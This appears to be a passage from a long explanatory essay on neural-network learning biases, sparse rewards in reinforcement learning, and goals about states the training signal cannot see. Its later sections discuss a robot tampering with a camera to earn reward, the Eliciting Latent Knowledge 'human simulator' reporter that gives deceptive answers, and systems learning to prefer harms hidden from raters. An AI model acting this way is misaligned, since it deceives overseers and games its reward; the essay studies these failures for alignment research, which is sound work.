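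Basri and colleagues then trained networks on single waves and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5%. The number of passes grew as k^1.94 for networks with one and five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a ten-layer network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The deep networks were only 256 neurons wide, so the prediction also holds for networks much narrower than those it was derived for.

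On the surface of a sphere, the training time grew roughly like k³, where k is the target's frequency. A circle has two input coordinates and a sphere has three, so the exponent is about equal to the number of coordinates. It keeps growing in calculations for higher dimensions. If the pattern continues, doubling the frequency of a target with ten input coordinates multiplies the training time by about a thousand.

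### Low frequencies first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, gave this tendency its usual name, spectral bias. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on the sum of ten waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50, using 200 evenly spaced points and 80,000 training steps. The network learned the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one and therefore accounted for much more of the loss. This fits the calculation above, in which the time to remove 95% of an error doesn't depend on the error's size.

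They also moved the trained weights a short distance in random directions, and the network lost the high frequencies first. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers that compute parity are similarly fragile.

Rahaman and colleagues also trained the network on real data, to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart, after adding a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise made the network worse on new images, but high-frequency noise hardly affected its best performance, because it learned the true labels first and fitted the noise later. Engineers can therefore avoid fitting some of the errors in their data by stopping training before the network learns them, but the network will also miss any correct detail that varies rapidly.

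In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same order on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using several types of network and loss. They distinguish *image frequency*, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, from *response frequency*, which is how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. A picture of a fence has a high image frequency, but spectral bias concerns only response frequency. Parity has a very high response frequency because flipping any relevant switch reverses the answer. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why networks generalize badly on parity.

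Not all step-by-step methods reduce low-frequency errors first, as neural networks tend to. In a comparison with a network on a standard equation from physics, the Jacobi method, a classical way of solving such equations by repeated correction, removed the high-frequency errors first.

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) traces the source of the bias in a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. For a neuron with incoming weight w, frequency k's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to the remaining error at that frequency times e^(−πk/(2|w|)). If w is 1, an error at frequency 5 affects the gradient about 500 times less than an equal error at frequency 1. A smooth curve contains little high-frequency variation, so adjusting it does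 little to correct a rapidly varying error. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the link between smoothness and learning speed to deeper networks.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Most of these experiments used small networks. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the bias in modern image classifiers. In one test, they lowered the confidence of each training label by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of images. The classifiers fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately, but had not fitted the highest frequencies after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily.

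In a second test, they gradually blended one image into another and recorded how the classifier's output changed along the way. On small photographs in ten classes, training made the output smoother between images of the same class and rougher between images of different classes. This gap in roughness was larger for more accurate classifiers. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the gap also widened, but for some networks the output became rougher within classes too.

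A well-trained classifier's output is nearly flat within a category and steep at the boundary between categories. An objective such as keeping a door locked has the same shape.

### Simple functions from random weights

Spectral bias is one case of *simplicity bias*, a tendency toward simpler functions among those that fit the data. Part of this bias exists before training. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew the weights of ReLU networks at random and found that the probability of getting a function falls exponentially with its complexity. They measured complexity by how much a standard compression method can shorten the list of the function's outputs.

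In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this bias explains why networks generalize. They used functions of seven switches, which have 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They trained networks on 64 of the patterns and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training patterns does no better than chance on the rest, since nearly all of those functions are complex.

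Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by using tanh neurons and larger starting weights. These networks did significantly worse on simple targets than networks with the original bias, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and only the stronger bias was enough to cancel this growth.

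They also cite evidence that SGD finds each function about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The preference for simple functions would then come largely from how weights map to functions, rather than from gradient descent itself.

That map depends on the design of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined many kinds of untrained networks. ReLU neurons, residual connections and layer normalization all favoured simple functions. With tanh or sine neurons, the complexity of the functions rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, also increased complexity, although transformers with random weights still produced simple sequences.

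A function can be simple in one sense but not in another. The parity of 100 switches takes one sentence to describe, yet it has the highest possible frequency. A short description of a goal is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn it early.

### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

A fixed preference for simple functions would not explain why networks often abandon a simple rule when they get more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can send a model and then correct its mistakes. Apart from a part that is the same for every model, the expected cost in bits is

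cost = L + N × D,

where L is the length of the model's description and D is the number of bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste. The best model is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose the robot can recognise authorised visitors by the colour of their badges or by their faces. The badge rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per visitor, while the face rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The face rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per visitor, so it uses fewer bits in total after 2,250 visitors.

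Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether handwritten digits were smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise, but its colour and a small watermark taken from a set of random patterns were also clues. In one experiment, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks once they had enough data to memorise them. More data therefore made the networks more reliable in the first experiment and less reliable in the second. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

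This agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how L was measured. Marty and colleagues estimated L by training a network on each feature separately and adding up its excess errors before it had learned the feature, so a "simple" feature is by definition one that networks learn from few examples. From these estimates, the theory predicts what happens when several features compete. It predicts sudden switches, whereas real networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while.

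Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex models. If a robot's base model already recognises faces, describing the face rule might take only a few bits, and the robot could adopt the rule after a handful of visitors.

### Weakening the biases

Engineers can change the order of learning in several ways.

In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLU with a "hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. They analysed a network with one input, n neurons and fixed incoming weights. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows like n⁴, so with 100 neurons the slowest part takes on the order of 100 million times as long to learn as the fastest. With suitably scaled hats, the ratio stays bounded at any width. When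 they trained all the weights on a sum of three waves, the ReLU and tanh networks learned the low-frequency waves first, while the hat network showed no such order.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design the neuron's response for each task. On addition with remainders, where the answers repeat in a cycle, networks with the new neurons learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks. On ordinary image classification the new neurons brought almost no benefit, so the usual simplicity bias seems to suit photographs. In another test, each picture combined a digit with a photograph, and either was enough to give the label. ReLU networks used only the digit, which was the simpler feature. Changing the neurons made the networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the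 digit.

**Optimizer.** Muon, a recent alternative to SGD, rescales each update so that strong and weak directions in a weight matrix change at the same rate. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns features one by one, from strongest to weakest, while Muon learns them all at once. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) adds that noise from small batches restores this one-by-one order in Muon.

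The frequency of a target depends on how the inputs encode the situation. Rahaman and colleagues placed the same wavy target on a circle and on flower-shaped curves. The network learned the high frequencies more easily on curves with more petals, because those curves already moved in and out rapidly.

Suppose the vault door should be unlocked during the day and locked at night. If the robot's input is the time of year, represented as a position on a circle, the right answer goes through 365 cycles around the circle. By the k² rule, the network would take about 130,000 times as long to learn this as to learn a rule with one cycle per year. If the input is instead the time of day, the right answer has a single cycle and is among the first things the network learns.

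These remedies show that the biases mostly delay the learning of complex functions rather than prevent it. However, Basri and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards on the circle. A delay can also be long enough to prevent learning in practice, as it is for the parity of 50 unknown switches.

### Goals that change abruptly

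Researchers have mostly measured these biases on functions with known right answers. The closest evidence about goals comes from reinforcement learning, where many systems train a network to estimate a *value function*, the total future reward expected from each situation. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) argues that such networks are slow to fit the rapidly varying parts of the value function. The researchers passed the inputs through a layer of waves of many frequencies, a one-line change to the code. The modified systems matched or beat the best previous results on difficult control tasks with a fraction of the computation.

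A value function can vary rapidly even if the objective does not. Suppose the reward depends only on how close the robot is to the diamond, and its route passes an open stairwell. If the robot steps to the side, it falls and can't continue, so the expected future reward drops sharply at the edge. A network that smooths over this drop will overestimate the value of walking near the stairs. The robot may then behave as if it cared less about the diamond than it does, because it misjudges the consequences of its actions.

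An objective can also change abruptly in response to small changes in the input. A contract may be valid with a signature and void without it, although scans of the two versions differ in only a few pixels. If the robot should release the diamond only for a signed contract, a network that works from raw pixels will probably first learn something smoother, such as releasing it for any document that looks like a contract. Enough training on unsigned contracts should correct this, but if training stops before then, the robot keeps the smoother goal.

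If the training data contain no unsigned contracts, nothing pushes the network beyond the smoother goal, however long training lasts. For example, in the physics paper *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to satisfy a symmetry equation that has infinitely many solutions, with only a little extra information, including the solution's value at one point. Training produced almost the same smooth function each time, within a few per cent of the physically correct one. The method worked because the correct functions happen to be unusually smooth. An engineer whose intended goal has sharp exceptions cannot rely on this bias towards smooth functions to produce it.

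A network can avoid the problem by first building a representation in which the goal is smooth. Once some neurons detect signatures, the contract rule is a single threshold on their output. The steep boundaries that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured suggest that ordinary training builds such detectors for common objects. A pretrained model probably has one for signatures.

Goal B would be easier to learn if the network represented the number of switches in S that are on. With 50 switches in S, the right answer would reverse 50 times as the count rises from 0 to 50, which is slow to learn but feasible. However, the network can't count those switches until it knows which ones belong to S.

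## Sparse rewards and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

In most of the examples so far, someone gave the robot the right answer for each switch pattern. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives only a score for what it did. If the score stays at zero until the robot succeeds completely, learning cannot start until the robot succeeds by chance.

### The policy gradient

A *policy* π(y|x) is the probability that a model responds to situation x with y, which can be a whole sequence of moves or words. In one situation, the expected reward is

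J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all possible responses. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is the sum of ∇π(y|x) r(x, y). Because ∇π equals π∇log π, this is an average over the model's own responses:

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)].

This formula is the *policy gradient*. The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make response y more probable, and the reward sets how far they move.

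There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the policy gradient by sampling a batch of responses and averaging r∇log π. If the reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each failure contributes zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the estimate is therefore zero unless the batch contains a success.

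Many recent systems use a variant called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. It replaces r with (r − mean)/(standard deviation), calculated across those attempts. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its multiplier is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so the failures also affect the weights. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every multiplier is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that the model has the most to learn from problems where every attempt fails.

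### A lock with twenty moves

Suppose the robot opens the vault by turning a dial 20 times, left or right each time, in the right sequence. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the vault and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a robot that turns the dial at random opens the vault about once in a million attempts. About one in 65,000 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that the robot has never succeeded, in which case its weights have not changed.

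The first success makes the next one much more likely. Suppose the robot has one weight per turn, equal to the log-odds of turning the right way, and updates after every attempt with a step size of 1. A single success then raises the probability of each correct turn from 50% to 62%, and that of the whole sequence from one in a million to about one in 13,000. On average, the second success comes about 80 times sooner than the first did, so nearly all the training time comes before the first success.

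Parity examples contain plenty of information, but gradient descent loses it by averaging. A failed attempt at the lock, by contrast, rules out only one of a million possible sequences, so even a perfect learner would gain almost nothing from it.

### Which step earned the reward

Even a success gives little information about which moves mattered. This is the *credit assignment* problem. A sequence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its moves, so the policy gradient multiplies every move's term by the same final reward.

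If only three of the 20 turns affect the lock, random play now opens it one time in eight, and each success reinforces all 20 turns equally. Over many successes, the leftward and rightward pushes on the 17 irrelevant turns tend to cancel. After 100 successes, the average push on an irrelevant turn is about a tenth as large as on a relevant one.

This is tolerable with 20 turns. But if there are 10,000 turns and only three are relevant, the irrelevant pushes after 100 successes combine to about six times the size of the useful ones, so most of the change in the weights is noise. It takes far more successes to separate the two, and until then the robot may keep habits that happened to accompany a success. Real tasks can be this long. A language model's actions are its tokens, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes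 that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier successes at games.

### Coverage and its lower bounds

Language models rarely start from random play, because pretraining has already made some responses much more likely than others. A model has good *coverage* of a task if it already gives a reasonable probability to the responses that would earn the highest reward. Huang and colleagues measure this by

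C = E[1/π(best responses|x)],

the expected number of attempts before a best response appears, averaged over situations. Low values of C mean good coverage. For the 20-turn lock and a random robot, C is about a million. A few hard cases can dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on 99 problems and once in a million attempts on the hundredth, C is about 10,000.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that poor coverage limits any algorithm that can explore only by sampling from models. They study models in which only the last layer changes, citing the evidence from Malladi and colleagues that fine-tuning often resembles kernel learning. Training also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the base model's, with strength β. Their coverage coefficient is the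 largest ratio between the probability that the ideal policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it. If rewards differ by at most 1 and the model has enough features, then in the worst case the number of samples must be at least on the order of

min(coverage coefficient, e^(1/(2β))).

The only alternative is to check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The second term is there because a strong penalty keeps even the ideal policy close to the base model.

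In the proof, only one response is good, and the base model almost never produces it. The learner can sample until that response appears, or it can search blindly for weights that make it likely. The number of tries the blind search needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

This limit applies to computation. The number of reward checks can stay small however poor the coverage is. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a weighted sum of features the learner can observe, so even a bad response helps estimate the weights. Their algorithm draws many samples but checks the reward of only a few informative ones.

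Learning is harder when all failures earn the same reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses this case for responses of N tokens, each chosen from k options, where only one response to each prompt earns a reward. The analysis covers training only the last layer, and assumes that suitable weights would favour each correct token by a margin γ.

If the base model gives the correct response probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise this to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Prompts on which the base model is no better than random are much harder, because α is then only k⁻ᴺ. Suppose they make up 5% of all prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case, *any* learner needs about kᴺ/γ² reward checks to get its error rate well below 5%. More pretraining can shrink the 5%, but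 they also show that no pretraining method can avoid the barrier in general unless it has enough labelled examples to make the base model accurate already.

The barrier disappears if a reward after every token shows whether the response is correct so far. The worst case then falls from about kᴺ checks to about N × k. For the lock, that is 40 checks instead of a million, because the robot learns whether each turn was right before trying the next. This feedback also solves the credit assignment problem, since each turn gets its own reward.

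### How good coverage can collapse

Training can fail even if the model starts with good coverage, because its responses change as it learns. Huang and colleagues construct a task with one prompt in which the base model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6, so 26 samples would include that response at least 99% of the time. Yet plain policy gradient can take exponentially many steps to learn it, even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. They call this *coverage collapse*.

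Policy gradient training can make a model less likely to produce the best response even as its expected reward rises. Suppose a model gives probability 1/6 to a perfect response with reward 1, 2/3 to a decent response with reward 0.9, and 1/6 to a useless one with reward 0. The expected reward is 0.77. Policy gradient changes each response's score (the number from which the model calculates its probability) in proportion to its probability times how far its reward is above average. That gives 0.039 for the perfect response and 0.089 for the decent one. The decent response's score rises more than twice as fast because the model produces that response more often, and the probability of the perfect response falls slightly as a result.

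In this example, the probability of the perfect response eventually recovers. In the task that Huang and colleagues construct, that probability first becomes exponentially small, and the gradient almost vanishes with it. Training can take a number of steps that grows like e^(1/√ε) to reach a reward within ε of the maximum. For ε = 1/10,000, that is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ steps, ignoring constants.

With a single prompt, the expected reward can rise without the probability of success rising only if the reward has intermediate values. If every response earns 0 or 1, the expected reward equals the probability of success, so the two must rise together. When a model trains on many prompts, though, its average success rate can rise while its probability of success on a few of them falls sharply.

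A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to come close to the maximum reward, but a weak penalty takes effect only after the best response has become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues fix this by repeatedly resetting the *reference policy*, the model from which the penalty measures distance, to the most recent version of the model being trained. The penalty can then be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement and these improvements add up. For models in which only the last layer changes, they prove that the number of samples and steps needed by several algorithms with such resets is governed by the base model's coverage. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already used resets.

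### One phrase and one competition problem

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage directly by varying how likely a model was to produce the rewarded response before training. The first task was to produce a line from the film *Forrest Gump* about a box of chocolates. The model received the sparse reward only for the complete line. The dense reward gave partial credit based on *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the line. They used four models from Qwen, a family of open models made by Alibaba, in whose names the number before the B is the size in billions of weights.

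| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in more than coverage, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of coverage. But Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the line before reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, fine-tuning raised the rate of producing the line from 0.00% to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning with the sparse reward then raised it to 100%. The model had therefore failed earlier only because it never produced the line.

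The second task came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and was to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives 67 pairs from one factor and 51 from the other. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The dense reward gave a total of 0.6 for five milestones and a full 1 for the right answer.

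Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts. This rose to 10.2% after training with a sparse reward and 92.2% after training with a dense reward. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer. Its success rate stayed at 0% under both rewards, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without the correct answer.

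Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model, but their tables support a weaker claim. Dense reward helped greatly where the model already succeeded once in 25 or once in 200 attempts, and not at all where it never succeeded in 10,000. The starting success rate needed for sparse reward to work also varied by task, since 3.5% was enough on the film line and 3.9% was not enough on the mathematics problem. Because the models were tested on the same problem they practised, these results cannot show whether they learned a more general skill.

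### What partial credit teaches

Adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*. It can reduce the number of attempts needed from a million to 40, but the engineer has to know what counts as progress. For goal B, the parity goal, a robot that tracks all but one of the switches in S still does no better than chance. The engineer could give partial credit for identifying each switch, but only if she already knew S.

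Partial credit also changes what training rewards. Models that Clay and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the film line produced an exact copy less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near miss earned almost as much. For the mathematics problem, they made later milestones worth more than earlier ones so that the model would not learn to complete only the first few steps. They also deducted points for repetition, because models often repeat early steps that earn credit.

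Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, measured this effect during a large training run. They trained models to write programs and formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. A correct but slow program earned a reward of 0.5, and a correct, fast one earned 1. In the model with 27 billion weights, slow programs rose to 67% of the correct ones, then fell to 0.4% once fast programs became common. The model with 9 billion weights found fast programs less often, and 30% of its correct programs were still slow when training ended.

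The half-reward helped both models make progress, but the smaller one partly kept the intermediate step as its objective. Shaping a reward therefore creates several possible objectives, and which one the model learns depends on how far it progresses.

### Does reinforcement learning add behaviours or amplify them?

If training can reinforce only what a model already does, the base model largely determines which behaviours reinforcement learning can produce. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 can detect abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

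*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models' correct answers were not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one collection, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

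Training can improve pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified model of reasoning as a path through a tree. They prove that standard methods increasingly favour common paths and forget rare ones, including those that are the only way to solve certain problems. Leaving out easy problems or adding a KL penalty helps to preserve the rare paths. Bu and colleagues caution that their model omits much of what large language models involve.

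Mingjie Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of solvable problems, especially where the starting model is weak. Wang and colleagues also found a large expansion when their 27-billion-weight model wrote specifications for 300 test problems. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 85.7% of them before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model could not, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

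The reward probably explains much of this difference. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, no attempt fully succeeded, so a success-or-failure reward would have given no training signal. Partial credit produced differences in reward within 88% of those groups. The starting model might still have caught up at larger k, since the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256. However, the gap may have narrowed partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

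The dispute is partly about what counts as amplifying an existing response and what counts as adding a new one. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the solution after enough attempts. Amplifying a response that appears once in a billion attempts is, for practical purposes, adding a new one. The useful question is whether training can raise the probability of responses that the model would never produce in a feasible number of attempts. Sparse rewards do this badly, and Yue and colleagues mostly used sparse rewards in their experiments.

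A few solutions from a teacher can improve the results of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds of a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, shows it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continues with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. Some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model adds abilities when reinforcement learning does not.

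Even a vague hint can raise coverage. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added the name of a strategy, such as "Generating functions", to some attempts, and trained the model to reproduce its successes without the hint. With this method, eight attempts per problem worked as well as 32 ordinary ones. For the lock, a hint that the first ten turns all go left would raise the chance of success from one in a million to one in 1,024.

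### Goals never achieved in training

The policy gradient formula implies that training cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, but this leaves open whether a model can acquire a goal that it never achieves in training.

Suppose each lock has a plate beside it with the combination written in arrows. The robot trains only on locks with five turns, which random turning opens once in 32 attempts. If there are many locks, following the arrows is much simpler than learning a separate sequence for each one. A robot that learns to follow the arrows can open the 20-turn lock on its first attempt, while random turning would take about a million.

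Wang and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens in practice. None of their 300 test problems appeared in reinforcement learning, so the model learned to solve the 33 additional ones by practising on other problems. But such generalization is not guaranteed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a small artificial task in which the base model had almost no chance of success on some prompts. With success-or-failure rewards, those chances stayed near zero throughout training, even as the model improved on other prompts. Rewarding each token raised them.

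An engineer may be able to instill a goal that is too hard for the robot to achieve in training by rewarding easier versions of it, provided the reward can detect success in those. For the same reason, she cannot rule out a harmful goal by checking that the robot never achieved it in training. A robot rewarded for moving chairs and boxes out of its way may treat a guard as another obstacle, even if no guard has ever stood in its path before.

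## Objectives about states the training signal cannot observe

A robot that never opens the lock gets no reward to learn from. With goal C, keeping the diamond actually in the vault, the robot may earn full reward every night, but a reward based on the camera is the same whether the camera shows the diamond or a picture of it.

### Identical rewards give identical gradients

Let U be goal C, and let V score 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Suppose nobody tampers with the camera during training, so U and V agree on every episode.

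Suppose two training runs start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, but one rewards U and the other rewards V. Both runs produce the same first batch of episodes. The policy gradient estimate is the average of r∇log π over the batch, and r is the same under U and V, so both runs make the same update. Their weights still match, so they produce the same second batch, and so on. After any number of steps, the two robots have identical weights.

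An engineer who wants the diamond and a con artist who wants only the picture would therefore train the same robot. When the two goals conflict, the robot might protect the diamond, the picture or neither. The reward cannot determine which, so the result depends on everything else about the run, such as the starting weights, the architecture, the optimizer and any earlier training.

No learning algorithm could tell the two goals apart here, because the data lack the information needed to do so. This differs from parity, where the data contain the needed information but gradient descent fails to extract it. Opening the vault by hand on a few nights would provide examples that distinguish the goals, though perhaps too few to affect what the network learns.

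The engineer sees the camera image but not the diamond, so the reward she computes is V. A robot pursuing goal C can therefore at best earn the same reward as one pursuing V. If the robot happens to cover the lens with a photograph of the diamond during training, it earns full reward even if the diamond is gone, and training then favours showing the picture over keeping the diamond.

### The translator and the simulator

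*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the ARC report behind the diamond example, examines whether training could at least make an AI system answer honestly about the diamond. It describes a system with two parts. The *predictor* receives a video of the vault and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. If the plan leads to a thief faking the camera image, the predictor must represent the fake somewhere to predict the image accurately. The *reporter* reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

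Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. They disagree when the tampering is too good for people to notice, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labeling the training cases ever make a mistake, the simulator copies it and so fits the labels better.

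Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who deliberately tampers with the camera can correctly label cases that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick people can think of, also fits those labels. That reporter still misses tricks that depend on something no person understands.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would make training select the translator even though the two reporters give the same answers. One candidate is a penalty on complexity, which favours whichever reporter is simpler. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, which has a fixed size, while the translator needs only a dictionary, which can grow with the predictor. Suppose the model of a person takes 10 million bits to describe. If translating "diamond" from a small predictor takes 1 million bits, the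 penalty favours the honest translator. If a much larger predictor represents the world in terms of atoms and fields, and translation takes 100 million bits, the penalty favours the simulator.

Penalizing slowness has a similar weakness, since a translator may have to read a great many of a large predictor's variables to answer one question. The translator can save time by reusing results the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to do a person's reasoning from scratch. This advantage helps only if the training questions are hard enough to make that reasoning slow. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising than the others they rejected, and leave open whether a clever choice of questions could make it work.

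*ELK prize results* describes the 197 proposals that the Alignment Research Center received after offering prizes in early 2022. One family of proposals rewarded reporters for giving varied answers. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, the translator's answers differ and the simulator's do not. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter can answer "safe" 90% of the time and "stolen" 10% of the time, regardless of what happened to the diamond.

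ARC rejects a method if it fails in even one plausible case, so these counterexamples do not show that training usually produces simulators. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

### Values about things nobody sees

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values are like Goal C. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. These are *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. People care about the actual state of these things, not only their own estimates of it. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether the friend is.

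Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country. If the pictures do not show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If they show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks it low, and the system may learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. A person's choices do not reveal these values either, because someone may care about strangers whose lives nothing they do will affect.

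A second difficulty would remain even if the training signal had access to every atom in the vault. "The diamond" is a variable in the engineer's model, and a predictor that tracks atoms may have no such variable. Somebody has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond, including whether an identical laboratory-grown stone qualifies. Some concepts correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but the objective may be undefined in a better model.

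Wentworth thinks there is some hope for objectives about ordinary objects. Trees form a repeated pattern that is useful for prediction, so a system with a very different model of the world could still recognise them. The same is probably true of diamonds, but it is less clear for happiness or fairness.

### What human feedback can identify

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, an algorithm fits a score to their choices, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of what the model did.

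Let G be the true score of a whole history of events. A standard assumption is that someone who sees everything prefers history 1 to history 2 with probability

σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and β measures how consistently the person chooses. Each probability reveals a difference between two scores, so with unlimited comparisons, the choices determine G completely apart from an added constant, which doesn't matter.

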